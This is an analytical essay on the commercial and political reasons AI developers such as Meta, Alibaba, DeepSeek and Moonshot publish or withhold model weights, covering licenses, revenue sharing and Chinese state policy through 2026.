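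Zuckerberg published a letter on 30 July 2025 saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". An analyst asked him about this on that day's earnings call (Meta, 2025). Zuckerberg said his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had never published everything, and he expected it to keep sharing leading models. But he said some models were becoming too big for most other people to use, and sharing those might be "primarily helping competitors". He also said that models approaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns.

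Apart from leaving out the need for sales, this is close to what OpenAI had said about GPT-3.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta then built a new family of models, Muse, and kept the first one closed. During 2026 it mixed closed and open releases:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta's own assistant; private API preview for selected partners |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Paid API |
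| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Paid API and Meta's coding product, Muse Code |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed; Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Paid API for Wonder; Muse Code subscription for Wonder Full |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Weights under a license with conditions |

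Even in April, Meta said it hoped to publish the weights of later versions (Quartz, 2026). Meta distilled the first to appear, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, from the larger closed model. Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2 only five days after launching it closed.

Muse Spark Open fulfilled that promise. The project behind PyTorch, a widely used programming toolkit for AI, announced it as version 1.2 in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token.

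Meta continued to withhold its strongest model when it launched Muse Wonder closed. Three days later, it published an older, weaker model. OpenAI had done much the same in 2025, though it published the weaker model first. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, had already described the two companies as converging on "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". It argued that this would leave users dependent on a few companies for the most useful AI.

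### Does revenue explain Meta's change?

In 2024, advertising brought in about $161 billion of Meta's $165 billion in revenue. On Meta's July 2025 earnings call, chief financial officer Susan Li said she did not expect generative AI to be a meaningful source of revenue that year or the next. Yet Meta was already hinting that it would withhold some models, and it closed Muse Spark three months before it started charging for access. Meta can't have closed the model to protect existing sales, although it may have been planning for future ones.

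Meta first charged businesses for a model in July 2026, when it began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, according to Quartz (2026). It then had sales to protect, and the 2024 essay's point that it had no such revenue to undercut no longer held. The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg put at roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. Meta also kept the model off outside marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which let customers switch easily between suppliers.

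The low prices somewhat resemble the Dominate strategy described by Xu and colleagues, in which a developer charges little so that customers gain experience with its model. They also suit a company with another source of income. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta and Google can subsidize models with advertising revenue, which companies that depend on subscriptions and API sales can't do.

Meta gets data as well as money from hosted access. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes lower Muse Spark 1.2 prices for customers who let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers. A customer who sends a million tokens and receives a million back pays $0.30 instead of $5.50. Meta gives up $5.20 of revenue on that exchange, so it must value the data, or the extra customers, quite highly. When someone runs published weights on another company's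 servers, Meta gets neither the fee nor the data.

Meta also wants Muse to power a better assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its glasses. If Meta published the model, a competing app could offer the same assistant. Zuckerberg said on the call that Meta could earn a much higher return by using its chips to serve its own users than by renting them out. If he is right, Meta can lose by publishing Muse even if it never sells access to it.

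### Size and cost

The claim that the biggest models are impractical for others to use looks weak after the release of Muse Spark Open. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Their combined memory allows about 1.25 bytes for each of the model's 816 billion parameters, so the computers must store them at lower precision than the two bytes common in training. The computers are expensive, but most users don't need them because seven outside platforms offered hosted access on the first day.

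Behemoth was more than twice as large and would have strained such a setup, but cloud companies could have hosted it.

The cost of building the models matters because it creates pressure to show a return. In Cheeky Pint's interview *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg recalled committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing whether the models would work. Once a company has spent that money, publishing a model doesn't increase the loss, and keeping it closed doesn't by itself recover the money. Quartz reported that Meta was under pressure from Wall Street to show a return when it began selling access.

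### Competitors' gains and safety

The timing of Muse Spark Open fits the worry about helping competitors. When Meta published it, the company already had two newer generations, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Lambert also judged it weaker than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, Chinese models whose weights had been public for two to three months, so competitors already had better models to copy.

It is less clear whom Meta feared helping by publishing Muse Wonder. Lambert placed it close to the leading closed models on traditional benchmarks, but the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 44 in November, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic would probably learn little from a model so far behind its own. In the race model of the previous section, a trailing team that cares only about the leader would have good reason to publish. Meta's decision to withhold Wonder makes more sense if Meta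 also worries about companies closer to its level, or about hosting companies reselling the model for less.

The license of Muse Spark Open protects against some of this. Lambert explains that companies using the model in products need a separate agreement with Meta if their whole business makes more than $20 million a month. They must also display the words "Built with Muse". The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is legally uncertain whether another developer can train on them. Meta placed almost no conditions on Glimmer, which is much smaller and worth less.

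Like most license conditions, those terms do more to protect revenue than to prevent misuse. But safety did affect the release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra training against misuse and said that the model met its risk thresholds. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about 1 point. The open version came out 71 days after the closed one, which suggests that Meta regarded the risks of version 1.2 as manageable. That is weak evidence about Wonder, which is more capable and may need more work or fail to meet the thresholds.

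Zuckerberg said in August that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). If the board blocked a release that Meta's managers wanted, that would be much better evidence of a safety motive than the July 2025 letter.

Meta had reasons to resume publishing its models that the arguments for withholding don't address. Zuckerberg presented the move as a way to prevent a few companies from controlling powerful AI and to compete with Chinese open models, and he asked Washington for help. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after recent models fell short, and to reassure investors. Patience sees the release as a way to get Meta's AI onto computers made by other companies. All of these motives are plausible, and Meta could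 act on them without losing many sales because stronger free models already existed.

European law offered little extra reward for opening the strongest models, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models. Constantin (2026) noted this in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, when Meta would not commit itself on Muse Spark 1.3.

### Google, Nvidia and Anthropic

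Google, like Meta, earns most of its money from advertising, which brought in about $265 billion of its parent company Alphabet's $350 billion in revenue in 2024. Google has published the weights of its Gemma models since February 2024, and the largest model in the 2025 generation, Gemma 3, had 27 billion parameters. It builds Gemma with research from its flagship Gemini line, which it keeps closed. A developer can experiment with Gemma on one computer and later pay for Gemini.

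Even a company that sells complements to its best model may earn more by keeping that model exclusive. Google rents out computers through its cloud business, which took in $43 billion in 2024, and publishing Gemini would raise demand for computing in general. But customers could then run Gemini on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers. Keeping it closed gives them a reason to choose Google. Gemini also improves Google's search engine and office software, which compete with other companies' products.

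Nvidia loses less than other companies by releasing free models because it sells chips to most of the industry, so it gains whichever cloud the models' users choose. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, data-centre products brought in about $115 billion of its $130.5 billion in revenue. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models along with much of their training data. It adapted some earlier versions from Meta's Llama, but had more reason to train its own models when Meta became a less reliable source of free ones.

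Cloud companies have a similar interest. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 some of them joined model developers and open-source groups in a public letter defending open weights. The signatories argued that open weights help customers avoid depending on one supplier.

Nvidia is only weak evidence about frontier models, though, because it hasn't had one to give away. Lambert described the best American open models before October 2026 as largely irrelevant to customers who needed the highest performance. If Nvidia did have a frontier model, it might hesitate to give it away, because OpenAI and other sellers of closed models are among the largest users of its chips. A free model good enough to take their customers could leave them with less to spend on hardware.

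Anthropic has no comparable business that would gain from free models. It sells access to Claude directly and through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, and it has published no Claude weights. It also argues that powerful models are dangerous, and in April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. Its commercial interest and its stated safety concerns both favor keeping the weights closed, so the decision to keep Claude closed doesn't reveal which matters more. Withholding Mythos Preview from general sale is better evidence of its motives, because Anthropic gave up paying customers.

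### What the economic explanation gets wrong

The simplest economic explanation is that companies withhold what they sell and give away what helps them sell something else. This fits the behavior of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but it doesn't explain why Google and Meta keep their flagship models closed. It fits them better if "what they sell" includes products that a model improves, such as a search engine or an assistant. But almost any company can then be said to profit from withholding almost any good model, which makes the explanation harder to prove wrong.

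If companies keep their models closed to protect sales, they should release a model once competitors offer something similar for free, or once they have a better one to sell. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, and Meta published Muse Spark Open after both conditions had been met. Reflection, a young American company that has said it will publish its models' weights, also fits this explanation. It has few customers to lose, and Nvidia is among its investors.

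Companies differ on whether to publish models they have retired. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling a newer generation. OpenAI has not published GPT-3, and Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models but has not promised to release them. Hardly anyone would pay for these models today, so lost sales are a poor explanation for withholding them. The companies may fear that the weights would reveal something about their methods or training data, which matters when authors are suing over copyright. They may also see a safety risk, or too little benefit to justify the work.

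Muse Wonder could show more clearly why Meta keeps models closed. If Chinese developers publish models as good as Wonder and Meta has moved its paying customers to a stronger model, keeping Wonder closed will protect few sales. If Meta still withholds it then, that would suggest the reason is safety or secrecy.

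## Why do Chinese companies publish strong models, and why do some stop?

OpenAI, Google and Meta publish models weaker than their best. In China, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published their best language models, while Alibaba has sometimes published its best models and sometimes withheld them. All three Chinese companies answer to the same government, so its general enthusiasm for open source can't explain why their releases differ. But they get their money in different ways. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek until 2026, Moonshot sells little besides its models, and Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business.

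### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. It chose the MIT license, which let anyone alter the model, sell access to it or use it to train other models. But less than four weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released V3, a general-purpose model, with restrictions on redistribution and large-scale commercial use (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

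The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so DeepSeek also published smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's output, which it could do only because Alibaba and Meta had published those models' weights.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his thinking in a 2024 interview, before R1 made the company famous, so his reasons weren't made up afterward to explain its success. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes him as saying that the advantages of closed source are temporary, since OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned DeepSeek respect. He also said the company wanted to reach the technical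 frontier rather than make a quick profit.

Few founders could take this attitude. Liang could because his hedge fund was covering DeepSeek's costs, so the company didn't have to show outside investors any revenue. His point about temporary advantages is weaker as a general rule. OpenAI has made billions of dollars from models that competitors matched within a year or so, because it had enough customers and chips to sell a lot in the meantime. DeepSeek was short of both before R1, so a temporary lead was worth much less to it.

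Demand for R1 soon exceeded what DeepSeek could serve. Its app became the most downloaded free app in the United States, and the company had to pause new registrations. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute the shortfall to poor planning for a sudden rush rather than a shortage of chips. DeepSeek had no cloud business of its own, and publishing the weights let other companies serve the users it couldn't. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a report from March 2025 that at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had integrated DeepSeek's models into their systems. Huawei offered the models to its cloud customers in South Africa.

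DeepSeek therefore reached many users without buying chips to serve them, but it gave up most of the revenue from those users. It did reportedly install models itself on site at some public agencies.

### DeepSeek since R1

DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and released V3.2 on 1 December. On 24 April 2026, it published a preview of V4, which TechNode (2026) described as approaching some leading closed models. DW reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and the cheaper V4-Flash has 284 billion. DeepSeek said V4-Pro clearly led other open models on tests of world knowledge and came slightly behind Google's best closed model.

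In October, DeepSeek published the 552-billion-parameter model V4.1-Flash-1017, again under the MIT license. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) calls this notable at a time when other developers are writing more restrictive licenses. The outside investors who began joining DeepSeek in June evidently either did not ask for stricter terms or did not get them. The license of the next Pro model will be a better test of their influence, because more revenue will be at stake.

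The same month, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the efficient software it uses to run models on its own servers. Brand and Lambert mention estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90% on tokens it sells using DeepInfer, and they say no leading lab had shared such tools before. Competing hosts can now use it to cut their own costs and undercut DeepSeek, so a company trying to protect its sales would have kept it secret.

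DeepSeek may hope its releases will make chips cheaper or more plentiful. On 2 December, it published DeepInfer code for Huawei's Ascend chips, which already handle a large volume of user traffic for V4.1 Flash, as 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (2026) reported. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute, told the newspaper that moving this work to Chinese chips could free some of the most advanced chips for developing new models. Chips are a complement to DeepSeek's models, so the company gains if outside engineers make Ascend more useful. However, it has not yet published all the components that a full online service needs, such as those that balance traffic across many copies of a model.

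DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights on 3 December in a risk policy that requires separate approval for publishing a model, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### Moonshot's move from closed to open

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, initially doubted that publishing models made sense. In March 2024, he said closed models would end up better because they attract more talent and capital. He thought publishing would "very likely be irrational" for a company with a leading model, but that companies that were behind might do it to cause disruption, since their models had little value otherwise.

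Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. It attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish later ones, according to the technology blog Interconnected. By Yang's reasoning, this meant that Moonshot was behind its competitors.

Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025. The next month, Yang described his reasons as a mixture of belief and market strategy. He said publishing did not help improve the base model but did help find customers, such as a startup that trains a specialized legal agent on top of K2. This seems to conflict with Jamison and Yu's estimate that outside developers' work improves a company's next model. Yang was in a good position to know, but he spoke only a month after the release, and outsiders' contributions may take longer to improve a model.

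Moonshot kept selling hosted access to models that anyone could download. By early March 2026, about a month after it released K2.5, its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Moonshot ran short of computing capacity, and some business customers offered tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepaid guarantees to get priority. Other companies hosting the same models can't have taken many sales from Moonshot while it was struggling to serve the customers it already had.

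### The Kimi K3 license

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, ran short of capacity within days, and published the weights on 27 July. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing lets a company use computing capacity that others have paid for. Chan thinks American chip restrictions make publishing more attractive to Chinese developers but don't fully explain why they do it.

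Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has enough memory to hold them, but few customers will want to buy one at Chinese prices. Most will therefore pay a host for access, and Moonshot wrote K3's license to get a share of those payments.

The terms in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* apply to any company that sells "model as a service", meaning fairly direct access to a language model. If such a company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The threshold counts all revenue, so Amazon exceeded it before selling any access to K3.

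Most other users pay nothing. A hospital can run K3 for its own staff, and a software company can build a legal assistant on it. If a product using K3 has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, its maker must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". For K2, this display rule was the only condition Moonshot added to the MIT license (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

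| Use of the model | Permissive license | Kimi K3 license | Hosted access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it inside a company | Free, on the company's own hardware | Free, on the company's own hardware | Company pays the developer |
| Building it into a product | Free | Free for most companies; large products must display the name | Company pays the developer |
| Selling access to it | Free for any host | Free for small hosts; others need an agreement | Only the developer and its chosen partners |
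| Altering the weights | Anyone may | Anyone may, with the same conditions on the result | Only as the provider allows |

In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds, according to three people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. It still had to settle with the large ones how to audit the number of tokens they sold, because only the host can count the tokens when it runs the weights on its own servers.

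On release day, Willison found seven hosts offering K3, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, a customer who buys a million of each pays $18. If the host owes Moonshot 30%, Moonshot gets $5.40 without using any of its own chips. Under a permissive license, Moonshot would get nothing. If Moonshot were the only host, it would get the whole $18, but it would have to pay for the chips and could serve only as many customers as those chips could handle.

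The license should also limit price competition. Hosts of R1 could cut their prices almost to the cost of the chips, but large hosts of K3 must also cover Moonshot's share. The matching prices on the first day are consistent with this, though hosts have little reason to discount a new model in short supply anyway.

The contracts create a political risk. Interconnected points out that American courts might treat downloading public weights as an exchange of information, which the government has limited power to stop. A revenue-sharing agreement with a Chinese company is a business transaction, which is much easier to forbid.

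Moonshot accepted that risk when it had more to sell and needed income more. Reuters cites an assessment that K3 was comparable to strong closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot was also preparing for a possible stock-market listing in Hong Kong. As its models approached the frontier, it became less willing to let other companies sell them without paying it, which fits Yang's 2024 argument fairly well.

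### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba has released Qwen models in many sizes, often publishing the smaller ones while keeping the largest closed. The table shows its main models and the change of leadership in 2026.

| Date | Model or event | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| June and September 2024 | Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 | Published, with stricter licenses for some sizes |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
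| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235 billion parameters | Published under Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| 4 March 2026 | Technical lead Lin Junyang announces his departure | |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed; Alibaba published two smaller Qwen3.6 models |
| By July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 12 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, on hosted offer since 3 August | Published |
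| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Alibaba had already withheld the weights of some flagship models before Qwen4-Max. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that the company had kept its top models closed since late 2025, and 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model whose weights it published. Some reports nevertheless make Qwen4-Max look like Alibaba's first move away from openness. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts it with "earlier Qwen flagships", which is accurate for Qwen3.8-Max and the largest Qwen3 model of April 2025, but not for the flagships between them.

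Qwen4-Max therefore returned Alibaba to its usual practice for Max models. The release that most needs explaining is the one in August.

### From renting out chips to selling tokens

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in 2025 that the company benefits from open source because it drives demand for AI and the computing it needs. In the quarter ending in September 2025, Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% from a year earlier. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that growth to developers who built on free Qwen models and ran them on Alibaba's paid cloud. That is plausible, but the revenue total doesn't show which models customers were running, and many may have rented chips to train their own models.

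The Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reports that in spring 2026, Alibaba earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue by leasing chips. Charging customers for using models brought in only a small share, at low margins, but chief executive Eddie Wu expected it to become a key source of growth. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had already built its cloud sales strategy around tokens.

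Alibaba's cloud business can gain from either releasing or withholding its best model, depending on what it wants to sell. Free models help it lease chips, but customers can buy tokens for a free model from other hosts, which hurts Alibaba's own token sales. If Alibaba keeps its best model closed, only Alibaba can sell tokens for it. As the company put more emphasis on selling tokens, it had more reason to withhold its flagship and keep publishing smaller models.

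This explains the closed models of 2025 and 2026 better than Lin's departure does. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max as a closed model about half a year before he left, so his departure can't have caused that decision. It may have removed an obstacle to later ones, since Lin was a leading advocate of open models. The Financial Times reports that senior managers pressured him over the money spent on open models. CnTechPost's *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring* reports, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, that executives feared free models would reduce API sales.

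The dispute was also about how to run the laboratory. Alibaba planned to divide the Qwen team into several groups, while Lin wanted to keep the initial training of models and their later refinement together. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) reports that, according to people inside the company, Zhou Jingren, who took over the AI division, had defined Alibaba's open-source strategy more than Lin had, so he doesn't seem to have been an opponent of open source. He seems to have favored publishing models when it suited the cloud business and withholding them when it no longer did.

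Rival Chinese developers added to the pressure on Alibaba. Around the Lunar New Year, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models that beat Alibaba's Qwen at coding, which was becoming one of the most valuable uses of AI. Alibaba was then spending heavily on free models that were not the best even in China.

### Why Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had been the highest-scoring Chinese model on one widely used index. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then gave customers a strong alternative that they would soon be able to download, so Alibaba had less to lose by publishing its own model.

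The dates support this explanation. *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 and promised its weights only days after Moonshot launched K3. Alibaba must have started training the 2.4-trillion-parameter model well before then, but it could have decided to publish the weights at the last minute. Similarly, after R1's release, Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, even though its chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models.

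Moonshot had also shown Alibaba how to publish a model while giving up less revenue. Alibaba had previously charged developers who hosted models on its cloud, but those who used their own data centres mostly paid nothing. 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026) describes a plan to collect a share of revenue from major users of Qwen3.8-Max, wherever they ran it. Reuters reported later in August that Alibaba was seeking such agreements. The hosted version also had extra features for business use. Alibaba was giving away less than it had with Qwen3, whose license let any host sell the model without paying.

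Political pressure could have produced the same timing. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at the Shanghai conference where President Xi Jinping called for open source, and officials allegedly ordered the company to publish. The conference and K3 came in the same week, so the dates can't separate the effect of political pressure from that of K3. Alibaba's attempt to charge large users doesn't resolve the question either, since a company under orders would still want to be paid.

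Neither explanation fully accounts for Qwen4-Max. If officials did press Alibaba to publish its best models, the pressure didn't last or didn't cover this one. Alibaba also still faced competition. It said Qwen4-Max beat Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, but on another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1.

By November, however, Alibaba already had a strong open model, 3.8-Max, on the market. It could use that model to keep developers interested in Qwen and sell the better Qwen4-Max itself. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, Qwen4-Max cut the average cost of a task from $4.43 to $1.67, so customers had a reason to pay for it even though they could download its predecessor. Meta has a similar arrangement with Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open.

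Alibaba didn't use the closed weights to raise its price. A million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost $10 with the closed Qwen3.7-Max, $8 with Qwen3.8-Max for overseas customers, and $6 with Qwen4-Max. Alibaba seems to have closed the model to bring more usage to its own service, at least for now. Safety may also have been a reason, since Alibaba gave Qwen4-Max extra safety training, but it could have done the same for a published model.

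### Five explanations for Chinese open models

In an August 2026 paper for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy propose five explanations for why Chinese companies publish their models: the models cost little to train; free models bring China prestige; they undermine American companies' revenue; China's financial system can absorb the losses; and free models create demand for Chinese cloud services, hardware and energy. They think several of these apply at once, which would make the practice more likely to last.

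Low costs explain why a company can afford to publish a model, but not why it prefers giving the model away to selling it, since a cheap model could be just as profitable to keep closed. Low costs do reduce the pressure to earn the money back, and Moonshot did ask for more as its models grew.

Training costs are also easy to understate. Kotasthane and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, but that covers only the training that turned an existing model, V3, into R1. DeepSeek had put V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, and neither figure includes failed experiments or salaries. Kotasthane and colleagues also give an estimate of around $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026.

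The three companies are also weak evidence for the idea that the state absorbed the losses. Kotasthane and colleagues describe cheap credit from state-dominated banks, public investment funds and vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training. Such help may have lowered costs throughout the industry. But private money paid for R1, Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba have financed Moonshot, and Alibaba has large businesses of its own. Fierce competition among Chinese developers is the part of this explanation that fits best. Tsai said that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Alibaba's AI team canceled its holidays and slept at the office until it had shipped a competitive model.

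### Did distillation make the models cheap?

American companies and officials say Chinese developers saved money by distilling American models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic later accused three Chinese companies. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture.

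Some of the evidence is public. K3 has identified itself as Claude when users asked what it was, and researchers found that on tasks with tools, K2 behaved more like one Claude model than some Claude models did like each other. Text from Claude therefore probably entered the training data. The evidence doesn't show how much money Moonshot saved or how much of the text it collected itself, since Claude's answers also circulate online.

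Chinese developers have other ways to save money. DeepSeek's models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them cheaper to train and run. Companies can also build on each other's published weights and methods, as DeepSeek did when it used Qwen for its smaller models. This lowers costs for everyone, but a company can use others' work without publishing its own. Distillation would at most explain why a model was cheap to make, not why a company published it. Alibaba, for example, has released similar models on quite different terms at different times.

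### Prestige, rivals and infrastructure

There is some evidence that companies publish models for the sake of their own reputation. Liang said he wanted respect, and publishing helped make Moonshot known to American programmers. There is less evidence that national prestige motivated the original decisions to publish. Kotasthane and colleagues see no evidence that the Chinese state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They suggest that officials began to treat open models as a source of influence after noticing the worldwide reaction to R1.

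There is less evidence that Chinese companies publish models to destroy American companies' revenue. Free models hold down the prices of closed ones, but a company with that aim would want as many hosts as possible to sell its model as cheaply as possible. DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models have that effect. Moonshot instead made large hosts pay, which keeps prices up, and Alibaba withheld its flagship again when releasing it might have put more pressure on American companies. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese company 01.AI, gave a simpler explanation, that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". This fits DeepSeek in 2025 and Moonshot after its first model failed.

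The infrastructure explanation applies mainly to Alibaba, which owns the cloud that should profit from free models. Contrary to that explanation, Alibaba withheld its best model more often than DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no comparable cloud. DeepSeek's work on Ascend chips, which could create demand for Huawei's hardware, gives the explanation some support, but Moonshot was negotiating to put K3 on American clouds.

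Another common explanation is that Chinese companies publish models because they lack the chips to serve customers. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this. They argue that China has spare computing capacity overall, and that Alibaba, which has the most chips, publishes the most models. Neither point is decisive. Moonshot ran out of capacity despite idle servers elsewhere in China. Alibaba publishes many models but usually kept its best ones closed, while companies with fewer chips published theirs. A chip shortage would produce roughly this pattern, though Qwen3.8-Max is the main exception.

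A shortage of chips and customers therefore explains more of the three histories than the paper suggests, because it reduced what DeepSeek and Moonshot could earn from a closed model. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek also gave away software that would have helped it use its own chips efficiently. Liang's stated beliefs may explain that better than any commercial motive.

Kotasthane and colleagues expect China to begin restricting its strongest open models around late 2028. By then, they think, a few large companies will dominate the industry, foreign customers will depend on Chinese clouds, and further free releases will do little to lower American prices. They predict developers might publish weights six months after the hosted launch, require licenses for the most capable models, or leave some features out of the downloadable version.

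Chinese companies were already doing milder versions of all these things by August 2026. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the hosted model and required large hosts to sign agreements. Alibaba waited nine days to publish Qwen3.8-Max's weights and reserved some features for its own service. Both companies had good commercial reasons for these limits, so stricter limits alone won't show that Beijing ordered them.

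## How far does Beijing decide what Chinese companies release?

The Chinese government can encourage a release, help pay for it, require permission for it or order it. Encouragement and funding leave the decision with the company. A permission requirement lets officials block a release, but only an order can make a company publish a model it would rather keep.

Chinese officials have encouraged open models for years and spent public money on AI, though much of that money also helps closed models. In October 2026, they proposed requiring permission to send the strongest models abroad. There is much less evidence that they have ordered any company to publish a model.

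### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

President Xi Jinping gave the most prominent encouragement on 17 July 2026, when he urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" (Webster's translation in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

Some observers took this line as an endorsement of open-weight models, whatever their risks. Xi did put openness first among his four points about AI. Three days later, an official at the industry ministry announced that Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The ministry presented this total as an achievement, so it presumably wants the downloads to continue.

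Webster thinks people who read the speech this way are ignoring the rest of it. Xi's second point was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he closed by asking for better measures against losing control of AI. Mandarin generally uses one word for both security and safety, so the second point can cover both attacks and accidents. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and a 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing them equally.

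Officials had already used the phrase "open source and openness" in a 2017 national AI plan, before the current kind of language model existed, to mean sharing software and technology in general. Webster concludes that Chinese leaders want both open models and control, and had not yet decided how to balance them.

While Xi praised openness in public that summer, his officials were discussing in private how to restrict it, which supports Webster. They had been holding talks since June about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and the companies involved included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

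Webster also infers that officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because the government could have stopped their release by legal or other means. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the releases. Officials may not have examined each model in time, or ministries may have disagreed about what to do.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make officials restrict open models. People in China have to verify their identity to get online, developers train some political censorship into the weights, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A model that helped people attack Chinese computer systems would be a more serious worry. Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, similarly told Shen (2026) nine days before Xi's speech that as open models approached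 the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China might decide they were too dangerous to release.

### What public money pays for

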